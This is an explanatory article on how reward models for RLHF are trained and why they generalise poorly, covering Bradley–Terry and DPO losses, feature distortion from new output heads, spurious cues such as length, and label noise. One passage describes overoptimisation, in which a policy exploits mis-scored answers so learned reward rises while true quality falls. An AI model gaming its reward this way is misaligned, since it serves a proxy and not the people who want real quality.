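# Reward models trained on noisy or small preference datasets: feature distortion, spurious features and generalisation

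## What a reward model is and how it is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to express how good the answer is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, so reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by human annotators or another language model.

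Much later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. In the last stage, the language model (called the policy in this role) learned by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of the training that now follows pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one the reward model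 scores highest is used.

### One preference pair, step by step

Each training example has a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Training starts from a pretrained language model, the backbone, which has usually had some instruction training already. The backbone processes the prompt and the chosen answer as one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector of activations, the hidden state, at each position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the loss applies only to the output at the final token, usually an end-of-sequence marker.

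A small new output layer, the reward head, turns that last hidden state h into a score. In its most common form it is linear:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as the hidden state, and b is a single number. The same backbone and head then process the prompt with the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4.

To turn two scores into a probability, reward modelling borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and puts the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, then dividing top and bottom by the chosen answer's strength leaves

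P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c and r_r are the two scores and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gap in the example is 0.8, so the probability is about 0.69. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

For the example, that comes to about 0.37. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, and the loss approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's.

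Training lowers the loss by adjusting the head and, through it, the backbone. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the marked preference, here 0.31. If the annotator had marked the opposite preference, that probability would be 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the strength 0.69, more than double. A pair whose label contradicts the model's scores therefore causes a stronger adjustment than one whose label agrees with them, whether the model or the label is wrong.

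Lambert notes that most practitioners train on the data for only one pass to avoid overfitting. Counting pairs can overstate how much data there is. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from one prompt. When they shuffled the pairs from different prompts together, the model overfit in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

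The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both makes them 11.2 and 10.4, but the gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. For the same reason, b in the linear head has no effect on the loss. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities. So if one answer scores 3 and an answer to a different prompt scores 2, the training loss gives no reason to think the first is better. Researchers who want a fixed zero point have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged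 zero.

### The language head and the losses that use it

A pretrained language model has an output layer, called the language head, that turns a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Standard reward-model training removes this layer, as Ouyang and colleagues did, and replaces it with a reward head that usually starts with random weights. From then on, no term in the loss requires the hidden states to remain usable for producing text. Lambert describes an early exception, a 2021 model for checking solutions to school mathematics problems, which was trained to judge solutions and predict the next token at the same time. This joint training did not become the default.

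Two common losses need the language head. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces answer y to prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The supervised fine-tuning loss, or SFT loss, on a chosen answer is

SFT loss = −log π(y_c | x)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Lowering the loss makes the chosen answer more probable, and the loss does not depend on the rejected answer.

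The other loss belongs to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They begin with the usual aim of RLHF: earn a high reward r while staying close to a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage. A coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The policy that best meets this aim has a known form,

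π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with implicit rewards in place of scores from a reward head:

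DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as probable. The implicit rewards are then about 0.30 and −0.07, the preference probability is 0.59 and the loss is 0.53. Unlike the SFT loss, this loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

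### Core features, spurious features and wrong labels

A preference pair records which answer was chosen but not why. The chosen answer may be correct where the other is not, but it may also be longer, more polite or full of bold type. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) therefore divide an answer's properties into core and spurious features. Core features, which they call "causal", make the answer better, as correctness does. Spurious features correlate with being chosen in the training data, but that correlation may not hold once the model is in use. Formally, they assume that changing an answer's spurious features without changing its core features would not affect human preferences.

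Length is the standard example of a spurious feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful.

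Length is an imperfect example of a spurious feature, because some prompts call for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Annotators may also favour length at equal quality, which is in tension with the formal assumption. Moya and colleagues reply that a feature counts as spurious because it should not determine the model's behaviour, even if it did sway the annotators, so calling a feature spurious is partly a judgement about what the model is for.

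Label noise occurs when the chosen and rejected labels in a preference pair are swapped. Random noise does not depend on the content of the pair, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic noise follows a pattern, as when annotators repeatedly choose the longer of two answers even though the shorter one is better.

Random and systematic label noise affect a reward model differently. Suppose one answer is truly preferred to another with probability 0.69, and a quarter of all labels flip at random. That answer then wins about 59.5% of the time, and a model that fits this rate exactly will set the scores 0.38 apart instead of 0.8. This is about half the correct gap, but the order is still right. Systematic noise can reverse the order, and collecting more labels from the same annotators will not correct it. The distinction is less clear in a small dataset, where random errors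 can happen to correlate with length or some other cue.

Labellers can disagree honestly, so disagreement is not always noise. The labellers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement, since if it gives one response a 0.69 probability of being preferred, nearly a third of honest judgements should favour the other. A single label doesn't show whether the labeller held an honest minority view or made a mistake.

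### Testing a reward model

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs it was not trained on, which is the share of pairs where it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. An in-distribution test uses pairs from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses pairs from a different source.

The change of source can be slight, as when Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on those of the group left out. The change can also be large, as when *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained on Unified-Feedback, a big collection of comparisons, and tested on three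 benchmarks with other kinds of prompts and answers.

In-distribution tests are poor at exposing spurious features. If longer answers win in the training data, they also win in test data from the same source, so a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers gains accuracy by doing so. An out-of-distribution test can remove this correlation, but it also changes many other things, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself identify the cause.

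A different failure can appear when a policy is trained against the reward model, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, including those with mistaken scores. In this failure, called overoptimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, requiring true reward to fall as learned reward rises, while Yang and colleagues also count a plateau in true reward as a symptom.

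Having people measure true quality at every step would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models. It then scored the answers that resulted from optimising against the smaller models. This setup treats the gold model's scores as true quality, so if the gold model scores long answers too highly, a smaller model that does the same is counted as correct.

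### Three claims about noisy and scarce data

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), brought together three claims about why reward models fail on unfamiliar data and what to do about it. One is that the new reward head distorts the features the backbone learned in pretraining, because the head's weights start out random and the loss reaches the backbone only through them. On this account, fine-tuning changes the features along the directions that the training data cover and leaves the rest as they were, so the changed and unchanged parts no longer fit together.

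Another claim is that training pushes the model towards spurious features when many pairs are mislabelled or there are few pairs. The two claims are independent. A randomly initialised head could damage the backbone even with perfect labels, and a model with undamaged features could still learn to score responses by word count. Either fault would lower accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

The last claim is that the same method counters both problems by keeping the language head and adding a text-generation loss, such as the SFT loss, while the reward head learns.

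## Why a new output layer can damage pretrained features, in theory

The claim that a new reward head distorts pretrained features rests on a result from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task, both of which add a new head. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains every layer. Full fine-tuning usually does better on in-distribution tests, but Kumar and colleagues proved that in a simplified network it can do worse out of distribution, and they traced the problem to the head's starting weights. Yang and colleagues cite this work as their reason to expect the same of reward models.

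### The two-layer model

The simplified network multiplies its input by a matrix and then by a vector:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B represents the pretrained backbone and turns x into k features, where k is smaller than d. The vector v holds the weights of the new head. Kumar and colleagues use squared loss, the sum of (f(x) − y)² over the training examples, and assume that training takes vanishingly small steps.

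The gradient of the loss with respect to B shows how training changes the backbone:

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

Each training example contributes its prediction error times the head's weights times its input to the gradient for B. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵢᵀu is zero for every example, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero. Training therefore never changes Bu, the pretrained features for that direction. The features generally do change in directions that the training inputs cover. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

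The harm occurs because training fits the head to the features that changed, but on out-of-distribution inputs the model also applies the same head to features that did not change.

### A worked example

Suppose the input has two numbers and the true answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which has weights (2, 2). The backbone computes a single feature with weights B = (0.707, 0.707). These point in the same direction as the true weights, so a head value of 2.83 would give the right answer. In every training input, x₂ is zero.

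Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves 0.707v = 2 for the head v. The solution, v = 2.83, gives (2, 2). The prediction is correct on the second axis too, although the training examples contained no information about it.

Full fine-tuning starts from a small random head, say v = 0.1, and can also change b₁, the first entry of B. The second entry stays at 0.707. The head v changes at a rate proportional to the error times b₁, and b₁ changes at a rate proportional to the same error times v. So v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.49. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, and the only positive values that meet both conditions are v ≈ 1.33 and b₁ ≈ 1.50.

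The weight on the second axis is then 1.33 × 0.707 = 0.94, and the finished model predicts (2, 0.94). It fits the training data perfectly, but its prediction on the second axis is less than half the true value. The head needed to grow from 0.1 to 2.83, but it stopped at 1.33 because b₁ also grew, and together they already fit the training data.

### The theorem, early stopping and LP-FT

Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers the general case. It assumes squared loss and good pretrained features, meaning that B starts close to a matrix from which some head could predict correctly both in and out of distribution. It also assumes a large shift, with test inputs that vary in every direction, and an input with over k more dimensions than the training data span. Under these assumptions, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a bound throughout training. The bound is higher when the starting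 head is further from the correct one, and lower when the pretrained features are worse.

If the features are poor enough, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Even with perfect features, it guarantees errors in only some of the uncovered directions, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that errors occur in all of them. A companion result shows that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD loss of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. In-distribution, full fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data and linear probing can't.

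Since the bound holds throughout training, stopping early does not help. In the example, the head rises from 0.1 to 1.33, so the weight on the second axis rises only from 0.07 to 0.94, well below 2. The head would have to reach 2.83 to bring that weight to 2, but the conserved difference would then put b₁ at 2.91 and the weight on the first axis at 8.24, about four times too high. The general proof likewise relies on the fact that a head that is right for the unchanged features is wrong for the changed ones.

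Other theory is more favourable to early stopping. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that, when very wide transformers learn from noisy labels and training stops at the right time, squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. This error is averaged over the distribution that supplied the training data, so early stopping could limit the fitting of noise and still leave errors in the directions that those data don't cover.

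A better starting head does help in Kumar and colleagues' model. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) first trains the head on frozen features, then trains the whole network. In the example, the second stage begins with v = 2.83 and no training error, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has zero OOD error throughout training when the pretrained features are perfect. But linear probing alone would have been enough in that case, and they call this guarantee only "a first cut result". They give no upper bound on the damage when the features are imperfect.

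A new head can start from better-than-random weights without a probing stage. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) describes classifiers, built on instruction-trained models, that initialise the new head with the language head's weights for the class names, such as "Yes" and "No".

### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues tested the predictions on ten distribution shifts in image classification. In a typical one, they trained a model on sketches of objects and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out of distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution accuracy, which a developer would not normally know, raised full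 fine-tuning's out-of-distribution average only to 61.3%. Linear probing tuned the same way reached 67.1%.

The exceptions also fit the theory. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on the two shifts whose test sets closely resemble the training set, by 92.3% to 82.7% on one of them. It was also more accurate out of distribution, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues switched to a backbone with weaker pretrained features.

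Their direct measurement of distortion is less clear-cut. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear model, features do not change at all in directions the training data doesn't cover. LP-FT moved both sets of features by about 0.001.

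These experiments date from 2022, and later ones have not always produced the same ordering. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%.

### Tests on language models

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) is the closest test on a language model. Tomihari and Sato approximate a nonlinear network by its behaviour near its starting weights. In this approximation, the change in the features of a text x is a sum over the training examples xᵢ. Each term is the product of the prediction error on xᵢ, the head's starting weights, and a measure of how strongly a training step on xᵢ affects the features of x. If the backbone is linear, this measure reduces to xᵀxᵢ,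 and Kumar and colleagues' result about uncovered directions follows.

Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why LP-FT protects features. They use cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which tends to give the head very large weights during linear probing. With such a head, a small change in the features causes a large change in the output, so the features need to change less during fine-tuning.

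They checked this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, by training it to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and testing it on three other sentiment datasets, which were out-of-distribution (OOD). Some runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the three OOD datasets averaged, and how far the features of the Amazon reviews moved.

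| Method | In-distribution | OOD average | Feature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 58.3 | 11.6 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 54.8 | 2.2 |

Probing first kept the features close to their pretrained values, as the theory predicts, but its benefit for OOD accuracy is much less clear. Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than full fine-tuning, but the average gain is 0.7 points, one of the three datasets shows a slight loss, and accuracy varied by one to three points between runs. LoRA moved the features five times as far as LP-FT did, yet had the best average accuracy. Probing before LoRA lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

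Linear probing performed worst, even though it cannot distort the pretrained features. This is probably because RoBERTa's features were not good enough for a linear head to predict sentiment reliably, which would violate the theorem's main assumption. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a random head makes the features change, but provides little evidence that this change reduces accuracy.

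*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives more support for preserving features, though it does not isolate the effect of a random head. It fine-tuned Pythia-160M, another small language model, on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. For the worst of ten pretraining runs, penalising movement away from the pretrained hidden states raised OOD accuracy from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%, depending on the layer. Pulling the hidden states towards those of a better pretraining run helped more, raising accuracy to 40.3%.

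Many other studies of fine-tuned language models can't settle whether a new output layer damages pretrained features, because they never add a randomly initialised head. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes this point about two studies that found strong OOD generalisation. Both phrased the task as text and used the model's existing language head to produce the answer.

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) likewise kept the language head when they trained PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Ordinary fine-tuning (with LoRA) averaged 62.6% on nine OOD datasets, compared with 59.3% for linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT), 55.0% for linear probing alone and 37.2% for the untouched model. Fine-tuning did no visible harm, and probing first lowered the average. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was safe because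 the model's structure and loss stayed the same as in pretraining. That would fit the idea that a new head causes the damage, but they did not test the same model with a random head.

### What carries over to reward models

A reward model learns from pairs, so the theory needs a small change. In the two-layer model, the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers is

r_c − r_r = vᵀBx_c − vᵀBx_r = vᵀB(x_c − x_r)

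Let Δ = x_c − x_r, and let p be the probability the model gives to the marked preference. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to B is −(1 − p)vΔᵀ. This has the same form as before, with Δ in place of a single input, so features now stay fixed for directions in which no two paired answers differ. For example, a dataset might contain answers in twenty languages, but if the two answers in a pair are always in the same language, training in this model does not change the features that separate languages. This would become a problem when the reward model later has to compare an answer in the user's language with one in another.

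The worked example gives the same result under the new loss. Suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights (2, 2), and paired answers differ only along the first axis. With plenty of pairs, the loss is lowest when the first weight is 2. The difference v² − b₁² still keeps its starting value, because the new loss changes only the error term that v and b₁ share. Full fine-tuning from v = 0.1 therefore ends at (2, 0.94) again.

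A reward model has to rank answers correctly, though, and a weight that is too small often doesn't change the ranking. If two answers differ only on the second axis, the weights (2, 0.94) still rank them correctly. The ranking can fail when the two features favour different answers. If one answer is better than another by 1 on the first axis and worse by 1.5 on the second, its true score is lower by 1, but the distorted model scores it higher by 0.59.

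If annotators never disagree about the order of similar answers, the logistic loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing. When the first weight reaches 10 under full fine-tuning, the second is only 2.2, whereas linear probing would have kept them equal. Longer training therefore makes the distortion worse, and the usual single pass over the data limits it.

Freezing the backbone prevents a new head from damaging the pretrained features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this when updating a reward model during reinforcement learning, partly to save computation. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that with frozen features and a fixed penalty on large weights, the Bradley–Terry loss has exactly one best head, so the starting weights no longer matter. Up to rescaling, that head is a weighted average of the difference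 vectors in the training data, with the most weight on the pairs it still tends to misorder. But a frozen backbone must already contain the right features. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, Li and colleagues gained 11 points of accuracy by unfreezing theirs.

Many current reward models are trained with methods between freezing the backbone and full fine-tuning. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), for example, trains models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with LoRA and a scalar head on about 95,000 pairs. Tomihari and Sato prove that in the linear model, LoRA changes the features in approximately the same pattern as full fine-tuning, scaled by a constant that depends on LoRA's settings. LoRA can therefore reduce distortion, but it does not remove the mechanism that causes it.

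In a real transformer, the same weights process every text, so a training step on one pair can also change the features of very different texts. The difference between changed and unchanged features is therefore one of degree, as it was in Kumar and colleagues' image measurements. The initial size of the new head's weights also matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different simplified network, in which fine-tuning begins by resetting the output weights to a chosen size. The larger that size, the less the final solution depends on what the network learned in pretraining. The analysis draws test and training inputs from the same distribution, so this possible harm from a new head does not require a distribution shift.

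The theory accommodates small datasets, since fewer pairs cover fewer directions, but it does not extend as easily to wrong labels, because every label in the worked example is correct. Random label flips could reduce the distortion, because they shrink the score gaps that the model learns. If flips lowered the best weight on the first axis from 2 to 1, full fine-tuning would end at about (1, 0.63), which is less lopsided than (2, 0.94). With few pairs, however, wrong labels might increase the distortion. A network with more dimensions than data can memorise them, and since a contradictory label produces a stronger adjustment, memorising it could move the features further. None of these analyses works out which effect is larger in a reward model.

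## How comparison data teach irrelevant features, in theory

Yang and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious features to wrong labels and small datasets. A reward model can also learn this reliance from plenty of correctly labelled data, if a spurious feature regularly accompanies the better answer in the source of the pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same source removes correlations that arose by chance in a small sample, but not those present in the source itself. Whether more pairs also help with wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabelled.

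### Cues that survive unlimited data

Moya and colleagues analyse a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Training changes only the weights, as in linear probing. Their theory is for DPO, which in this model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers' features. The same equations describe a linear reward model when β is 1 and the reference weights are zero.

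Take one core feature and one spurious feature, say correctness and length. Let Δc and Δs be the chosen answer's values minus the rejected answer's. Write μ_c and μ_s for the averages of Δc and Δs over all pairs, and V_cc, V_ss and V_cs for the averages of Δc², Δs² and Δc·Δs. When score gaps are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and the loss on unlimited data is lowest when the weight on length is

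w_s = 2(V_cc μ_s − V_cs μ_c) / (V_cc V_ss − V_cs²)

The numerator contains two sources of spurious weight. The μ_s term is mean spurious bias, which here means that chosen answers are longer on average. If V_cc and V_ss are 1, V_cs is 0 and μ_s is 0.1, length gets a weight of 0.2. The other term, correlation leakage, can give length a weight even when chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average. If μ_s is instead 0, μ_c is 0.3 and V_cs is 0.5, the weight is −0.4, so leakage makes the model penalise length in this case.

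The theorem generalises this to many features. It assumes that

- the score is linear in fixed features, which divide cleanly into core and spurious ones;
- changing the spurious features alone would not change human preferences;
- the score gaps, scaled by β, are far below 1 for nearly all pairs;
- no weighted combination of the feature differences is zero in every pair.

If there is any mean spurious bias, or any correlation between core and spurious differences, the best weights on the spurious features are nonzero for all but a vanishingly small share of the possible averages. The exceptions are the averages for which the two terms cancel exactly.

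A second theorem applies when the model is used on data from a different source. It splits the model's shortfall there into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training pairs, and a shift error, which does not depend on that number. The proof also assumes, among other things, that features and weights are bounded. More data from the training source brings the model closer to the best weights for that source, including the weights on spurious features. These spurious weights do harm only if the correlation changes. For example, relying on length does no harm on average if longer answers remain better to the same degree.

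### When an irrelevant feature gets no weight

This seems to contradict a standard fact of statistics. Suppose annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores that depend only on the core features, and the reward model has access to those features. The true weights then minimise the loss on unlimited data, because they make the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. These weights are zero for length, however closely length correlates with quality.

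The word "generically" reconciles the two results. Let a be the true weight on the core feature. When score gaps are small, Bradley–Terry annotators produce the averages μ_c = ½aV_cc and μ_s = ½aV_cs. Substituting these into the numerator gives

V_cc · ½aV_cs − V_cs · ½aV_cc = 0

So mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. The theorem excludes such cancellation as a coincidence, but annotators of this kind always produce it, because a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model links the averages that the theorem allows to vary freely. Moya and colleagues do note that their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry annotators.

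Real reward models probably don't meet the conditions for exact cancellation, because they can't perfectly measure the quality that annotators judged. Suppose the differences in true quality have variance 1, the model's core feature equals quality plus noise with variance 0.25, and length equals quality plus independent noise with variance 1. When score gaps are small, the best weight on length is a quarter of the weight on the core feature. It would be zero if the core feature had no noise, and the two weights would be equal if both features were equally noisy. Although the annotators ignore length, it carries information about quality that the noisy core feature lacks. Networks can measure length much more easily than correctness, so real reward models could plausibly learn to use length in this way.

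In their experiment closest to reward modelling, Moya and colleagues gave each simulated answer a hidden quality and ten core features, each equal to the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They also gave it a shortcut feature, equal to six times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. They scrambled all the features with a fixed random network, then used the pairwise loss to train a small network to score answers. This small network was in effect a reward model without a pretrained backbone. When the test data reversed the spurious correlations, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. But the shortcut was much better evidence of quality than the core features, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it.

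Their main linear experiment is a weaker test of the theory because the simulated annotators' choices depended on the spurious features as well as the core ones, so a correct reward model would also give the spurious features nonzero weight. In a separate run, the annotators responded only to core features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights rose above the value the formula predicts, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps.

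The weight on an irrelevant feature such as length can be expected to rise temporarily even when its final value is zero. At the start of training, the model gives both answers in every pair the same score, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers are longer on average, this step increases the weight on length, and later steps have to reduce it. Suppose the true weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on length, both features have unit variance, and their correlation is 0.75. In the small-gap approximation, the weight on length climbs to 0.31, when the core weight is 0.59, before falling back towards zero. Reward models are usually trained on each pair only once, so training may end before the weight on length has returned to zero.

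Missing comparisons can also prevent it. In a small reward-model demonstration by Moya and colleagues, the spurious feature and one core feature always differed by the same amount between two answers, so the loss depended only on the sum of their weights. The true weights were 0.1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, but 0.05 for each fit equally well, and gradient descent from zero would reach the second solution. More copies of the same comparisons can't separate the features. This setup violates the theorem's last assumption. It also resembles the uncovered directions in the theory of feature distortion, although here the features never change.

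### Chance cues in small datasets

In a small sample, a feature unrelated to quality in the source can appear more often in the chosen answers by chance. For example, a yes/no feature might be present in exactly one answer of each pair, with an equal chance of being in the chosen or the rejected one. In 100 pairs, the number of times it appears in the chosen answer follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability of 60 or more is 2.8%, so of 1,000 such features, about 28 will appear in the chosen answer at least 60% of the time. About as many will appear in the rejected answer that often, and the model can use those too, by giving them negative weights.

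With 1,000 pairs, the chance that a given feature reaches 60% is less than one in a billion. With 10,000 pairs, 60% lies 20 standard deviations above the mean, so practically no feature will reach it.

Combinations of features make the problem worse. A linear model with more independent features than training pairs can fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a reward head trained on 100 pairs can do this unless a penalty on the weights or a short training run prevents it.

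Developers can tell chance cues from cues built into the source by testing the reward model on held-out pairs from that source. A chance cue usually disappears in the new pairs, so relying on it lowers accuracy, while relying on a built-in cue does not. If a reward model does well on these pairs but badly on pairs from elsewhere, a small sample is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Wrong labels

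Suppose each label flips at random with probability ε. If people prefer one answer with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With a flip rate of ε = 0.25, a preference of 0.80 becomes 0.65, so its distance from an even split falls from 0.30 to 0.15. In general, flipping multiplies this distance by 1 − 2ε. The number of pairs needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of the distance, so a flip rate of 25% requires roughly four times as many pairs, and a flip rate of 40% requires about 25 times as many.

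Random label flips weaken the signals from relevant and spurious features in the same proportion. If longer answers win 60% of the time under correct labels, they win 55% of the time after a quarter of the labels flip. In the formula for w_s, a flip reverses the signs of both Δc and Δs, which leaves Δc², Δs² and Δc·Δs unchanged. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels therefore multiplies the averages μ_c and μ_s, and every weight, by 1 − 2ε. With unlimited data and small score gaps, random flips do not favour spurious features. With larger gaps this is only approximately true, because the noisy labels' probabilities stay between ε and 1 − ε and so no longer follow a Bradley–Terry curve.

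In a small dataset, random label flips favour irrelevant features that match the labels by chance. Suppose a core feature belongs to the chosen answer 65% of the time under correct labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this to 57.5%. The flips don't make chance matches less common, because an irrelevant feature was already equally likely to match either label. In 100 pairs, about 28 of 1,000 irrelevant features still reach 60%, and they now look more useful than the core feature. So Yang and colleagues' two conditions, many wrong labels and few pairs, are worse together than either is alone.

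Label errors that correlate with a feature can do more damage than random ones. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, but one label in five comes from an annotator who picks the longer answer without reading. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the time, although only a tenth of the labels are wrong. If a tenth of the labels had been flipped at random instead, the longer answer would still have won 50% of the time.

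The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Suppose length agrees with quality in 70 of 100 pairs and conflicts with it in 30, and annotators get 20 labels wrong. If the errors fall at random, quality should match about 80 of the labels and length about 62. If all 20 errors fall on the conflicting pairs, quality still matches 80 but length now matches 90, so a model that uses only length fits the data better than one that uses only quality. It is plausible that errors would concentrate on these pairs, because a pair is hard to judge when the worse answer looks more impressive.

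Other pairs are hard because the two answers are almost equally good. If annotators guess on these, the random labels can reduce the reward model's reliance on spurious features.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues turn this effect into a method called tie training. The developer adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and randomly labels one answer in each pair as preferred. The loss function stays the same.

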